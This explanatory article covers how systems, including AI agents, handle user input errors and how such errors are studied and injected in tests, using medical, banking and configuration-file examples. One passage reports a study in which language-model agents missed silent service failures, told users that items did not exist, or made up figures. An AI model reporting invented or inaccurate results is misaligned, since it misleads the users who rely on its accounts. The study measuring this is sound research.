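# How AI systems handle user input errors, and how this is tested

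## What counts as a user input error

A user input error is a wrong value, or a garbled or untrue statement, that a person mistakenly gives a computer system. People mistype numbers, pick the wrong unit from a menu, skip fields, misspell names and state false claims as fact. How much the error matters depends on what the system does with the entry.

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse keys in. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, quote a US Food and Drug Administration safety newsletter about a patient whose ordered rate was 6.8 millilitres an hour. The nurse programmed the pump for 68, and the patient died the next day. The newsletter attributed the event to accidental programming and found no malfunction, but it added that design flaws in the pump may have contributed. The decimal-point key needed a harder push than the digit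 keys and the pump gave no feedback, so a nurse could easily believe that the point had registered when it had not.

Such devices log the final number but not the keys the user pressed, so Thimbleby and Cairns think it conceivable that the nurse keyed 6.8 correctly and that some internal state of the pump turned it into 68. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with equipment, use the term "use error", which leaves open who is to blame. It means a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result neither the maker intended nor the user expected.

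A pump does little with a number except run at that rate, but other systems do more. A prediction model is a formula, usually fitted to records of past cases, that uses the facts about a new case to estimate something, such as a patient's risk of dying in hospital. A language model is trained to predict text, and it answers questions and follows instructions written in ordinary language. An agent is a language model that takes actions with software tools, such as changing a booking or a record. The more a system does with an entry, the harder it is to spot a wrong entry from the output. A wrongly entered 68 is still visible on a display, but nobody can tell from a risk estimate of 14% that the patient's weight was mistyped.

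### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. According to *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), Reason defines an error as either an action that does not go as the person intended or an intended action that was the wrong one.

In a slip, the person knows the right value but enters it wrongly. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a doctor who means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg. In a lapse, the person forgets something. For example, a clerk stops halfway through a form to answer the telephone, comes back to the wrong place and leaves the date of birth empty. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. Someone who thinks a weight field is in pounds when it is in kilograms may type 159 accurately. Reason defines a mistake as a failure "in the selection of an objective or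 in the specification of the means", as reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course.

Kohn and colleagues warn against treating slips as minor, as the everyday sense of the word suggests, because patients die from slips as well as from mistakes. Skilled users make errors too, and according to Thimbleby and Cairns, these are more likely to go unnoticed because skilled users automate their actions and watch the display less.

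This scheme is hard to apply when designing or testing a system because the entry rarely shows the cause of the error. Thimbleby and Cairns describe a spreadsheet cell containing "3.1." with a stray full stop at the end. Excel treats the cell as text, and its SUM function counts it as zero without a warning. The cell looks the same whether the typist hit the point twice (a slip), thought a closing full stop was harmless (a mistake), or wanted to falsify the accounts.

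*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) contrasts Reason's approach with that of the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who classified errors by how they visibly depart from a plan of action, such as when a step is left out, repeated or done too early. Reason's categories have helped designers understand why errors happen, while Hollnagel's have been more useful for detecting errors automatically, which makes sense because a machine can observe only the visible departure. Input errors also need to be described in both ways, by why the person made them and by how they appear in what the system receives.

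### What the system receives

Take a form that asks for an adult patient's weight in kilograms and accepts anything from 20 to 300. The patient weighs 72 kg.

| Kind of error | What arrives | Can a check on the value alone catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed value | 7.2.0 | Yes; no number has two decimal points |
| Out-of-range value | 720 | Yes, given the limits |
| Implausible value | 27 | Only with tighter limits; otherwise the check needs the patient's age or height |
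| Plausible wrong value | 78 | No |
| Missing value | Nothing | Yes, if the form demands an entry |
| Wrong unit | 159, the weight in pounds | Only if the conversion carries the number past a limit |
| Wrong field | 175, the height in centimetres | Only if the number breaks a limit of the field it lands in |
| Wrong person | 64, the weight of the patient in the next bed | No, unless the two people differ wildly |

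The rows overlap because "malformed" and "plausible" describe the value, while "wrong unit" and "wrong person" describe how it came to be wrong. For example, a weight entered in pounds can be a plausible number of kilograms. Range checks either refuse an entry outside set limits (a hard limit) or warn the user and let them continue (a soft limit). They work best on errors that look odd. Detecting other errors requires a second piece of information, such as another field, an earlier record or the document the user was copying from.

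Checking the value alone would not have caught the pump error, because sixty-eight is a well-formed number and an ordinary rate for many infusions. Only a check against the drug or the doctor's order could have caught it. Some pumps store limits for this purpose, and Thimbleby and Cairns consider them a useful further check, provided that the limits themselves are free of errors.

These errors also occur in text. Most misspellings are answer-preserving errors. For example, writing "diabetis" does not change the correct answer to a medical question. A false statement, such as a user's claim to take a drug once a day when the label says twice, is more like a plausible wrong value, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is false.

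An input can have the correct number but the wrong unit, as in a recent error at the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb. On 6 February 2026, Bithumb was due to pay customers 2,000 won each, a little over a dollar, in a promotion. According to The National's *Bitcoin blunder* (2026), an employee reportedly entered the payout in bitcoin instead of won. Customers' balances rose by 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $40 billion, instead of 620,000 won, worth $423, and staff took 20 minutes to notice. Bithumb later reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million), according to Lee's *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026). Checking the number alone would not have stopped the payment, but comparing the payout with the exchange's holdings could have, because Bithumb apparently did not have that much bitcoin.

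### How far out

Thimbleby and Cairns offer a measure of size for numerical errors. Let *i* be the number that the user intended and *a* the number that the system finally acted on. The error is an out by *r* error if

*i*/*a* ≥ *r* or *a*/*i* ≥ *r*, for some *r* greater than 1.

For the pump, *i* is 6.8 and *a* is 68, so *a*/*i* is 10 and the error is out by 10. It is also out by 2 and out by 5, because the definition sets only a minimum factor. Missing decimal points and extra zeros produce factors of ten, so researchers usually count errors that are out by 10. Bithumb's error was a factor of about 95 million, roughly the price of one bitcoin in won.

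The definition deliberately does not depend on what the user typed. If the nurse keyed 6.8 and the pump dropped the decimal point, this is still an out-by-10 error, because the patient received the drug at the rate the pump used.

The size of an error is a poor guide to its harm, though, as Thimbleby and Cairns acknowledge. Being out by a factor of 2 with an intravenous chemotherapy drug would probably be far more serious than being out by a factor of 10 in a count of vitamin C pills. Ratios also hardly suit some scales. If a nurse swaps two digits and records a temperature of 36.8 °C as 38.6, a healthy patient appears feverish, yet the reading is out by a factor of less than 1.05. The measure also cannot be applied to an empty field or a misspelled word.

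### Refuse, ask, correct or carry on

A system that receives a wrong value can refuse it, ask the user about it, correct it, or proceed as if it were valid, and each response is right in some situations.

Rejecting an entry is appropriate when no legitimate case could require it. Nobody weighs 7.2.0 kilograms, so rejecting that entry only delays the user by a few seconds. Rejection does more harm when the limit is based on someone's guess about which values are realistic, because users then can't enter a value that is rare but true. For example, a patient who really weighs 310 kg still needs a dose, even if the system rejects that weight.

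Correction is right when only one intention makes sense. Misspelled words are easier to correct than mistyped numbers, because the rest of the sentence usually shows which word was meant, while a mistyped digit often has no such context. A program might reasonably change ".3" to "0.3" in some settings, but Thimbleby and Cairns point out that a user entering a drug dose may have meant 3 and hit the decimal point by accident.

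When an input has two plausible readings and a wrong guess would matter, the system should ask which one the user meant. *Jais 3* (2026) applies this rule to an Arabic-centred language model, which should answer the intended question where it can recover it and otherwise ask. The paper gives the example of a user who wants to compare start-ups in Riyadh with those in "Duba". This may be a misspelling of Dubai, but Saudi Arabia has a city called Duba, so a model that silently corrects it may answer a question the user didn't ask. The developers prepared 20,000 examples of such ambiguous misspellings but left them out of the final run, which included a separate set of 5,131 questions where the intention was clear.

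A system should carry on with nearly every entry, because nearly every entry is correct. It can also sensibly carry on when an error is too small to matter, such as 1.3 instead of 1.31, or when missing information doesn't affect the task, such as a patient's middle name when ordering a blood test.

Three of these responses were used within fifteen minutes during a trading error at Citigroup in London. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, describes the error in its *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the firm £27.8 million. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed that figure into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. This created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

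The software first showed the trader 711 warnings in a single pop-up list, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Two hard limits then blocked $248 billion of the order. A last pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further controls blocked or suspended most of the rest, but the system still sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, and the loss was $48 million.

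The regulator's main complaint was that the London desk had no hard limit on the total size of such an order, although the equivalent New York desk had introduced one in 2013. It also criticised a pop-up that let traders dismiss warnings they had not read. The hard limits worked without any help from the trader, whereas the confirmation prompts relied on someone who believed the entry was correct. Any confirmation prompt has this weakness, however well it is worded.

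### Silent failure

In a silent failure, the system acts on a wrong value without any sign of a problem, as the spreadsheet does when it counts "3.1." as zero. Citigroup's software, by contrast, produced hundreds of warnings.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often services accept faulty requests from other programs without reporting an error. The researchers sent 219 slightly wrong requests, of the kind an agent might plausibly produce, to live commercial data services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by job and by the size of their employer, and expects the size range with a comma, as in "51,200". With the comma it returned 28,417 people. With a hyphen, "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as when the researchers left the range out. The service had ignored the size range and reported success, so a person reading the result would have had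 no reason to doubt it.

Whether a service failed silently depended on how its makers had written down the accepted values. When the limits were in a form that software can check, a wrong value produced an error message in all 111 cases. When they were only described in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. Every request passed through a gateway that checked it against the declared limits, run by the researchers' own company, Monid. The 111 of 111 result therefore shows what happens when limits are enforced, not when a vendor only publishes them.

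Li and colleagues had twelve language models work as agents with these services. The models noticed a silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases they told the user that the requested item did not exist, and in another 12% they made up a figure.

Silent failures most obviously happen when a system carries on with a wrong input, but they can also happen when it corrects the input. If a model changes Duba to Dubai without saying so, and the user meant Duba, it has failed silently. If the model states which city it assumed, the guess may still be wrong, but the user can see it. Stating the value it used is also about the only remedy when a wrong value is plausible, because the system has no grounds to refuse or question it.

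### Attacks, faulty sensors and bad training data

Wrong inputs also come from people who want the system to fail. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an adversarial attack as one where "input is intentionally manipulated to trick the system". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a well-known demonstration in which changes invisible to the human eye led an image classifier to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

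Attackers search for the input that does the most damage, while honest errors arise by accident from typing slips and misunderstandings. A system may therefore handle ordinary typing errors well and still be easy to attack, and testing for one gives little information about the other. The UK's Health and Safety Executive similarly distinguishes people's unintentional errors at work from deliberate violations, such as padding an expense claim. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies this distinction to industrial accidents.

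Reason's categories do not apply to a faulty sensor, because a sensor has no intention to depart from. Its errors also differ from human ones. A thermometer drifts or sticks at one reading, but it does not leave out a decimal point or confuse two patients. The infusion pump is a borderline case, because a key that fails to register a press is a hardware fault that looks like a typing error.

Errors in training data can begin with the same slip as a user input error. If a nurse mistypes a patient's weight, the mistake distorts that patient's risk estimate. If the hospital later uses the record to fit a new prediction model, the wrong weight also slightly alters the formula for every patient afterwards. Testers can study the first effect by putting errors into the inputs of a finished model. To study the second, they have to corrupt the records and train the model again.

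## How people mistype numbers and words

To test a system with realistic errors, testers need to know which errors people make and how often. Evidence on how people mistype numbers is scarce. Many medical devices do not log keystrokes, and *A Taxonomy of Number Entry Error* (Wiseman, Cairns and Cox, 2011) reports that outsiders cannot freely obtain the logs of those that do.

The final value alone does not show which errors the user fixed or which number the user meant. Researchers who study typing on phones have a similar problem. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) collected their data through a web page. For security and privacy reasons, web pages often cannot detect which key a phone user pressed, so the researchers had to infer the keys from changes in the text.

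Researchers can study typing errors by giving people a known number to type and recording every keystroke, or by comparing a finished database with the documents that clerks copied.

### Provoking errors with numbers

Slips with numbers are too infrequent to study easily in natural conditions, so Wiseman, Cairns and Cox designed two tasks to provoke them and recorded participants' keystrokes. Twenty people aged 22 to 27, nearly all postgraduate students, did both tasks on an iPad.

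In the memory task, the screen showed 30 numbers of two to five digits, one at a time. Participants typed the number before the one on screen, so they had to hold two numbers in their heads. In the audio task, they copied 30 eight-digit numbers from the screen while listening to a two-note sound that played every two seconds. Sometimes a similar "emergency" tone replaced it, and they had to press a reset button. The task also varied whether they could reset at once or only after finishing the number, but this did not significantly affect the errors.

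In the memory task, participants left 226 errors uncorrected, or one for every 2.65 numbers. In the audio task, they left 26, or one for every 23 numbers. Both tasks overloaded participants on purpose, so neither figure is an everyday rate.

Participants also corrected a smaller share of their errors in the memory task (35 errors, about 13%) than in the audio task (64 errors, about 71%). This is probably because the target number stayed on the screen in the audio task, while in the memory task they could only check against memory. A nurse who reads a rate from a chart and then walks over to a pump relies on memory in much the same way.

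The researchers sorted 350 errors, including some from pilot sessions, into 21 codes. Where two codes fitted, the more specific one took precedence, so 785 for 784 counted as "out by one" and not as "digit wrong". These were the eleven commonest codes:

| Code | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 16.9% | 78 for 55 |
| Digit(s) wrong | 13.7% | 6.62 for 6.64 |
| Anagram | 12.3% | 81496 for 89416 |
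| Skipped | 11.1% | Nothing for 35293 |
| Digit(s) missing | 6.6% | 82.7 for 82.57 |
| Digit(s) added | 5.4% | 5.06 for 5.6 |
| Zero instead of decimal point | 5.1% | 71508 for 715.8 |
| Incorrect pattern | 4.0% | 1464 for 1646 |
| Decimal point missing | 3.7% | 3228 for 322.8 |
| Out by an order of magnitude | 3.4% | 3.948 for 394.8 |
| Out by one | 3.4% | 53.81 for 52.81 |

The other ten codes covered the remaining 50 errors.

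Many of the common errors seem to have started before the participant began typing. For example, one person who had to remember 51.95 typed 51.25, apparently after mixing it up with the next number, 725. The researchers inferred such causes from watching the sessions and did not test them. The memory task produced most of the errors, so it is not surprising that memory failures make up most of the list.

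Other errors had more to do with the keypad. Its zero and decimal-point keys were swapped compared with an ordinary calculator, and participants confused the two 25 times. Wiseman, Cairns and Cox point out that two infusion pumps, the Baxter Flo-Guard 6201 and the Alaris IVAC Signature Edition Gold, also depart from the standard positions. Training is unlikely to help much, because years of using ordinary keypads have made reaching for the wrong key a habit.

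Before this experiment, researchers mostly had to guess which errors people make. Thimbleby and Cairns, who modelled keying errors on an infusion pump, mentioned three kinds: numbers out by a factor of ten or more, numbers without their leading zero (.437 for 0.437) and numbers that the user ended too early (9589 for 95890459). Wiseman, Cairns and Cox found that these kinds made up only 5.72% of the errors they collected, and concluded that research had looked at only a small part of the problem.

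That figure is somewhat too low for the earlier work, because each error received only one code. Typing 3228 for 322.8 makes the value ten times too large, but it was coded as a missing decimal point. Including errors in which a decimal point was omitted, added or swapped with a zero raises the share that were out by a factor of at least ten to about a sixth. Most errors were still of other kinds, and many of them, such as 6.62 for 6.64, produced a plausible wrong value.

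Experiments with random numbers also differ a little from real work. CHI+MED's *Data entry*, a summary by a British research project on the safety of medical devices, reports that the numbers hospital staff type follow patterns and that people type familiar numbers faster than unfamiliar ones.

### Error rates in ordinary data entry

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled their error rates after removing outliers. When one person typed paper forms into a database, 0.29% of fields were wrong, or about one in 345. With double entry, where two people type the same form independently and a third settles any differences, the rate was 0.14%, or about one in 700. Even the single-entry rate is less than a hundredth of the rate of uncorrected errors in the memory task.

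Error rates varied widely around these averages, from 0.04% to 6.5% for single entry and from 0.04% to 0.33% for double entry. Garza and colleagues warn that research teams count errors differently, which can change a rate by a factor of two or more, and that teams with low rates are more likely to publish them. The true rates may therefore be higher. The review stops before web-based forms with automatic checks became the usual method, so it can't show how much those checks help.

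Finding the right value caused more errors than typing it. When staff had to look up the value in a patient's medical record instead of copying it from a prepared form, 6.57% of fields were wrong, more than twenty times the 0.29% rate for single entry. People who fill in a risk calculator from a patient's notes have to both find and type the values, so their error rate is probably higher than 0.29%.

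Error rates for typing from forms were somewhat higher in a later survey. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* describes a tobacco survey of almost 33,000 households in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 2015–16. Typing everything twice exposed errors in 0.5% of the fields about households and 0.7% of the fields about individuals. At least one error appeared in 4% of household records and 24% of individual records.

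Low rates per field can thus add up to many faulty records, but the errors are not spread evenly. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (2018) gives figures for four study sites, each with up to about 1,000 values per person. At one site, Dangassa, 1.54% of values were wrong at first entry. There, 56% of the records had no errors, and the faulty ones had 35 each on average. If the errors had fallen at random, nearly every record would have contained several. One plausible explanation is that a single slip, such as skipping a line, put a whole run of values in the wrong place. At another site, Gambissara, only 0.015% of values were wrong, and the faulty records had fewer than two errors each.

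Double entry, or typing the data twice, removes far more errors than checking by eye or reading the values aloud, according to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (2020), which covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. This holds whatever the clerk's skill, and even when the same person types everything twice. In these trials, however, the errors had little effect on the conclusions about the drug. A trial averages over many patients, which reduces the effect of a few wrong values, whereas a dose or a risk estimate for one patient depends directly on that patient's numbers.

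### Errors in words

Researchers usually describe typing errors in text by what happened to the characters. There are four basic kinds:

- **Insertion:** an extra character, as in "typoist" for "typist".
- **Omission:** a missing character, as in "tpist".
- **Substitution:** a wrong character, as in "typust".
- **Transposition:** two neighbouring characters in the wrong order, as in "shoudl" for "should".

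The examples come from *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a computer model of a person typing on a phone. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) links the four kinds of error to finger movements. A finger that hits a neighbouring key instead of the intended one causes a substitution, and a finger that hits both causes an insertion. Transpositions often happen when one hand types ahead of the other, so they mostly affect letters that different hands type. The likely errors therefore depend on the keyboard layout.

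The four kinds do not cover every error. Someone may double the wrong letter ("lokk" for "look") or type a sentence with Caps Lock on. A phone's autocorrection may also replace a word with one the user did not mean. This error is harder to catch than a misspelling because the new word is spelled correctly, and it can change the meaning of the sentence.

People leave more errors when typing on phones than on computers. Palin and colleagues had 37,370 volunteers copy 15 English sentences each on their own phones between September 2018 and January 2019. The volunteers left 2.34% of characters wrong, compared with 1.17% in an earlier study of physical keyboards that used the same method. They also pressed backspace less often, 1.89 times per sentence compared with 2.29. Palin and colleagues suggest that people leave more errors on phones because correcting them is more trouble.

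Of the errors that remained, 55.6% were substitutions, 33.3% omissions and 11.1% insertions; the analysis had no separate category for transpositions. Volunteers who used only autocorrection typed 43 words a minute, compared with 35 for those who used no aids, but left about as many errors. The volunteers came from a typing-test website and were 24 years old on average. A smaller sample that matched the US population by age and sex had nearly the same error rate (2.25%), but the study excluded anyone over 61.

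Age and illness can change both the number of errors and their kind. Shi and colleagues compiled results from earlier experiments in which people typed on touchscreens without correcting anything:

| Group | Words per minute | Insertions | Omissions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 young adults, average age 24 | 29.4 | 0.25% | 0.17% | 3.47% |
| 8 people with Parkinson's disease, aged 47 to 72 | 19.8 | 6.63% | 1.13% | 12.38% |
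| 15 older people, aged 67 to 89 | 4.7 | 4.60% | 10.80% | 5.80% |

Transpositions were below 1% in every group. Parkinson's disease often makes the hands shake, which would explain the many wrong and extra letters. The older group mostly left letters out, and Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to cognitive causes such as forgetting.

These groups are very small, and the older people's results come from a different experiment. Inexperience may also explain some of the difference, since the researchers first had to familiarise the older participants with touchscreens. Still, the contrast is large enough to matter for testing, because a test that copies the errors of young phone users would contain mostly substitutions and reveal little about how a system handles the missing letters typical of the older group.

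### Noticing one's own errors

A typing error reaches the system only if the person doesn't correct it, which depends partly on how much they care. Shi and colleagues report that 30 Finnish speakers in a laboratory, who were told to leave no errors in the sentences they submitted, corrected about 94% of their wrong keystrokes. People who took an online typing test on a standard phone keyboard without autocorrection corrected only about 59%. The online typists had less reason to be careful, though the groups also differed in language and keyboard.

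People often don't check a number after typing it. In *The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior*, Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 22 people who each copied 180 numbers, sometimes while playing Tetris. In 75% of entries, participants pressed the confirmation key without a final look at the number. In 21% they compared it with the original, and in 4% they looked only at what they had typed. They skipped the final check more often when they were also playing Tetris, in about 78% of entries compared with 68% without the game. The analysis did not count checks that participants may have made while still typing.

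The design of the device influences where people look. *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compared two designs found on infusion pumps. One was a numeric keypad, and the other had up and down keys that changed the displayed number in large or small steps. Twenty-two people entered the same 100 numbers, all between 0 and 10, with each design by clicking on-screen keys with a mouse. On four entries the software imitated a key bounce, a hardware fault in which one press registers twice. The analysis covered 18 of the participants.

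| Average per participant | Keypad | Up and down keys |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left unnoticed, out of 100 entries | 3.61 | 1.56 |
| Planted faults left unnoticed, out of 4 | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Time looking at the keys | 271 seconds | 186 seconds |
| Time looking at the display | 26 seconds | 553 seconds |
| Time per entry | 1.65 seconds | 8.2 seconds |

People using the keypad watched the keys and missed 43% of the planted faults. With the up and down keys, they had to watch the display to know when to stop, and they missed only 7%.

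This is good evidence that the up and down keys help people notice a faulty device, but weaker evidence that they help people notice their own errors. Without the planted faults, the averages fall to about 1.9 unnoticed errors with the keypad and 1.3 with the up and down keys. Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues planted no faults and found no significant difference between similar designs, with 1.36% of entries wrong on the keypad and 1.41% on the up and down keys.

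The stronger argument for up and down keys is that they lead to smaller errors. In the experiment by Oladimeji and colleagues, unnoticed errors changed the number by 70.9 on average with the keypad and by 0.93 with the up and down keys. Keypad users left out the decimal point 28 times. Nobody did so with the up and down keys, because that display always showed the point. But the design also caused some errors. It displayed 7.4 as 7.40, and one participant 17 times entered numbers such as 7.04 instead of 7.4. Using the up and down keys also took about five times as long in both experiments, which is a problem on a busy ward.

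In a 2013 experiment cited by Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues, participants who were explicitly told to double-check their numbers still caught only 36% of their errors. Asking people questions before they enter a number seems to work better. CHI+MED reports that people made far fewer errors after answering questions about the number's format, what it measured and why they were entering it.

The 2013 experiment also tried a checksum, an extra number that the computer can calculate from the others. On a pump, for example, the rate multiplied by the time should equal the volume. Participants entered all three numbers, and the comparison caught every error. A checksum requires more typing and only works where the numbers are related in this way, but it does not rely on people checking the display.

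## How test errors are generated

Most testers create errors themselves because waiting for users to make them is slow. Garza and colleagues found errors in 0.29% of fields filled in by ordinary typing. At that rate, a tester would need about 34,000 entries to collect 100 errors, and would have to start again after each design change.

In error injection, the tester alters a correct input and observes what the system does. The tester knows the correct value, so a wrong result is easy to recognise even when the system gives no warning. Choosing alterations that a person might make is harder. Methods range from simple ones that assume nothing about people to elaborate simulations of their finger movements, memory and vision.

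### Boundary values and random input

For a boundary-value test, the tester needs to know only the limits of a field. If a form accepts weights from 20 to 300 kg, the tester enters 19, 20, 21, 299, 300 and 301 and checks that the form refuses only 19 and 301. Programmers can easily write "less than" when they mean "no more than", and testing a value at the limit exposes this mistake, unlike testing one in the middle of the range.

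The length of an entry also has a boundary. *Safer user interfaces* (Thimbleby, 2015) describes how Grete Fossbakk, a customer of a Norwegian bank, lost $100,000 by repeating one digit. Norwegian account numbers have 11 digits. Fossbakk typed an extra 5, making 12, and the first 11 matched somebody else's account number. The money went to that account, and the recipient spent it. A tester who typed 12 digits into the field would have seen that the bank's system did not reject them.

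Some boundaries do not appear in any specification. *Unreliable numbers* (Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns, 2015) reports that the decimal-point key on the Baxter Colleague infusion pump stops working once the number exceeds 99, so a nurse who keys 100.5 gets 1005. A tester who worked only from the pump's highest and lowest permitted rates would have no reason to try numbers just above 99.

In fuzzing, a program sends a system huge numbers of random entries and records which ones make it crash or freeze. Thimbleby and colleagues cite a 1990 study that used this method on the standard programs of the UNIX operating system. Fuzzing requires no knowledge of the system or its users, and it is good at finding malformed values that no programmer thought of, such as a number with four minus signs.

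Fuzzing has two weaknesses as a test of how a system handles human error. First, hardly any of the entries look like slips. If the program draws three characters at random from the 95 that an ordinary keyboard can print, only about one entry in 640 will consist entirely of digits and decimal points. Second, random entries have no intended value, so fuzzing finds crashes but misses most silent failures. If the program sends 68 to an infusion pump and the pump runs at 68, the test shows no error, because there is no intended value, such as 6.8, to compare it with.

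### Errors in configuration files

*ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) generated errors from a description of how people make mistakes. It tested server software, which reads its settings from configuration files. An administrator usually edits these text files by hand, and most lines contain the name of a setting and its value, such as the amount of memory a database may use.

The program ConfErr generates three kinds of error. Spelling errors are inserted, omitted, substituted or transposed characters, and wrong capitals. For structural errors, the program deletes, duplicates or misplaces whole lines or sections, as someone might when copying and pasting carelessly. Semantic errors are correctly written settings that make no sense, such as two that contradict each other. An administrator who misunderstands the software might make this kind of mistake.

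ConfErr uses a keyboard map to replace characters realistically. It looks up which key produces the correct character and whether Shift is held, then chooses a character that a nearby key produces with Shift in the same state. A capital M can therefore become N or K, but not n or Q.

ConfErr runs the rest of the test automatically. It puts one error into a working configuration file, starts the server with that file and runs a few simple tasks. For a database, it creates a table, fills it and looks something up; for a web server, it fetches a page. The server may fail to start, start but fail a task, or complete every task. Each trial took between one and six seconds.

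Keller and colleagues deleted settings and misspelled names and values in the standard files of two databases, MySQL and Postgres, and the Apache web server:

| | MySQL | Postgres | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors injected | 327 | 98 | 120 |
| Server refused to start | 270 (83%) | 76 (78%) | 46 (38%) |
| Server started but failed a task | 1 | 0 | 6 (5%) |
| No visible effect | 56 (17%) | 22 (22%) | 68 (57%) |

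The last row mixes dangerous errors with harmless ones. Setting names in Postgres and Apache aren't case-sensitive, so a wrong capital there changes nothing, and ignoring it is the right response. Counting silent failures requires separating errors that change the meaning from errors that don't, and these totals combine them.

MySQL lets administrators write 10M for ten million, but it ignored anything after the first such letter. It therefore accepted "1M0", probably a typo for 10M, as 1M, which made the setting ten times too small. It also accepted a memory setting of 1, below the minimum of 8, and used its default instead without a warning.

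Postgres did better with one plausible wrong value. ConfErr dropped a digit from a setting, changing it from 153600 to 15600. A check on that value alone would have passed it, but Postgres did not start because the setting had to be at least 16 times as large as another one.

In the table, MySQL missed a smaller share of errors than Postgres, but the two standard files contained different settings. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used files with most of the available settings, excluding yes-or-no settings, and made 20 misspellings in each setting's value. Postgres caught more than three-quarters of the misspellings for almost 45% of its settings, while MySQL caught less than a quarter for about the same share of its settings. All these programs date from around 2007, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging today's databases.

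Semantic errors took more work because an expert has to write down each one. The researchers took theirs from a published list of common errors in domain name servers, which translate names such as example.org into numerical addresses. They reported four in detail. One server, BIND, caught two of the four. Another, djbdns, missed those two. The two that BIND missed could not occur in the djbdns test file, because djbdns let the administrator create both records in a matching pair with a single line.

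ConfErr has no figures for how often administrators make each error. Keller and colleagues quote estimates that slips and lapses account for about 60% of human errors in general, misapplied rules for 30% and faulty reasoning about unfamiliar problems for 10%, but they did not weight their tests by these figures. The program chose errors at random within each class. A result such as 17% is therefore a share of the injected errors, and the share among real administrators' errors could be quite different.

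### Simulated key presses

ConfErr produces a finished file with an error in it. People using a keypad often notice a slip and press delete, and they can also make mistakes while correcting it. Thimbleby and colleagues included these corrections by simulating the key presses.

The test program picks a random number and works out which keys a user should press to enter it. It then introduces typing errors by doubling, omitting or replacing a key, swapping it with the next one, or inserting an extra key. Sometimes the simulated user notices the error and corrects it. At the end, the program compares the number on the device with the number it picked.

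The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that the user does not try to repair an error. The risk, *r*, is the probability that the final number differs at all from the intended one. The researchers tried 100 values of *v* and simulated 100 million entries on each of eight designs. Four were copies of common commercial designs, which they had to reconstruct by studying how the devices behaved, and four were their own proposals.

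If *v* is zero, the user tries to repair every error, so the risk should be zero too, but it was above zero on two of the commercial designs. Suppose a user who wants 6.8 presses the decimal point twice, notices, and presses delete once before typing the 8. The iPhone calculator of 2015 ignored the second point, so delete removed the only point it had stored. The result was 68, ten times too large, even though the user had corrected the slip properly. A test that injects only finished wrong numbers could not find this fault.

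Risk rose linearly with *v* for every design, and the fitted lines did not cross, so the same design was safest whether users noticed most of their errors or hardly any. Researchers can therefore rank the designs without knowing *v*, which is hard to measure.

The ranking does depend on other assumptions. The simulation made all five typing errors equally likely at each key press, which Thimbleby and colleagues consider comparable to their laboratory results. But people may double some keys more often than others, and a design that mishandles a second decimal point looks worse the more often simulated users press that key twice. Simulated users also always pressed the right keys when repairing an error. This may have helped a design with no delete key, where the user clears the number and starts again. That design came out slightly safer than one with a delete key that worked properly.

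One proposed design rejected any number more than five times larger or smaller than the intended one. A real pump could do this only with access to the doctor's order, so the design's low risk is an estimate of what such a check could achieve under good conditions.

The simulation also leaves out misreading and misremembering, which probably caused many of the errors that Wiseman, Cairns and Cox collected. It only generates mistakes made while typing the correct number. It also omits limits on the length of a number and the clicks and beeps that confirm a key has registered.

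An earlier simulation by Thimbleby and Cairns had no delete or clear key and counted only errors that were out by a factor of ten. They found that a better design could halve the probability of such errors. According to CHI+MED, the method works best when the seriousness of an error can be measured objectively, as with a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten.

Testers can also simulate pumps that have no digit keys. In *Safer "5-key" number entry user interfaces using differential formal analysis*, Cauchi, Gimblett and colleagues (2012) ran key sequences containing slips on every combination of a set of design features. Their method requires at least two analysts to do this, because programming faults in such devices are often subtle.

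### A simulated typist

Thimbleby and colleagues chose the probability of each slip, whereas Shi and colleagues calculate it from a simulated user's movements, memory and eyesight. Their model, Typoist, takes a phrase, a phone keyboard and numbers describing the user. It produces the final text and a record of where the user looks and taps and what they correct.

Slips come from the finger. The faster it moves, the more widely its landing points scatter, so it may hit a neighbouring key or miss the keys altogether. Speed also makes accidental double taps more likely:

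*P*(*v*) = 1 − *e*^(−*kv*)

Here *v* is the speed of the finger (not the vulnerability of the previous model) and *k* is how prone this user is to double taps. If the finger isn't moving, the probability of a double tap is zero. If *kv* is 0.01, the probability is about 1%. At twice that speed it is about 2%, and at ten times the speed it is about 9.5%, because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 100%. Typoist uses the same formula for taps in the wrong order.

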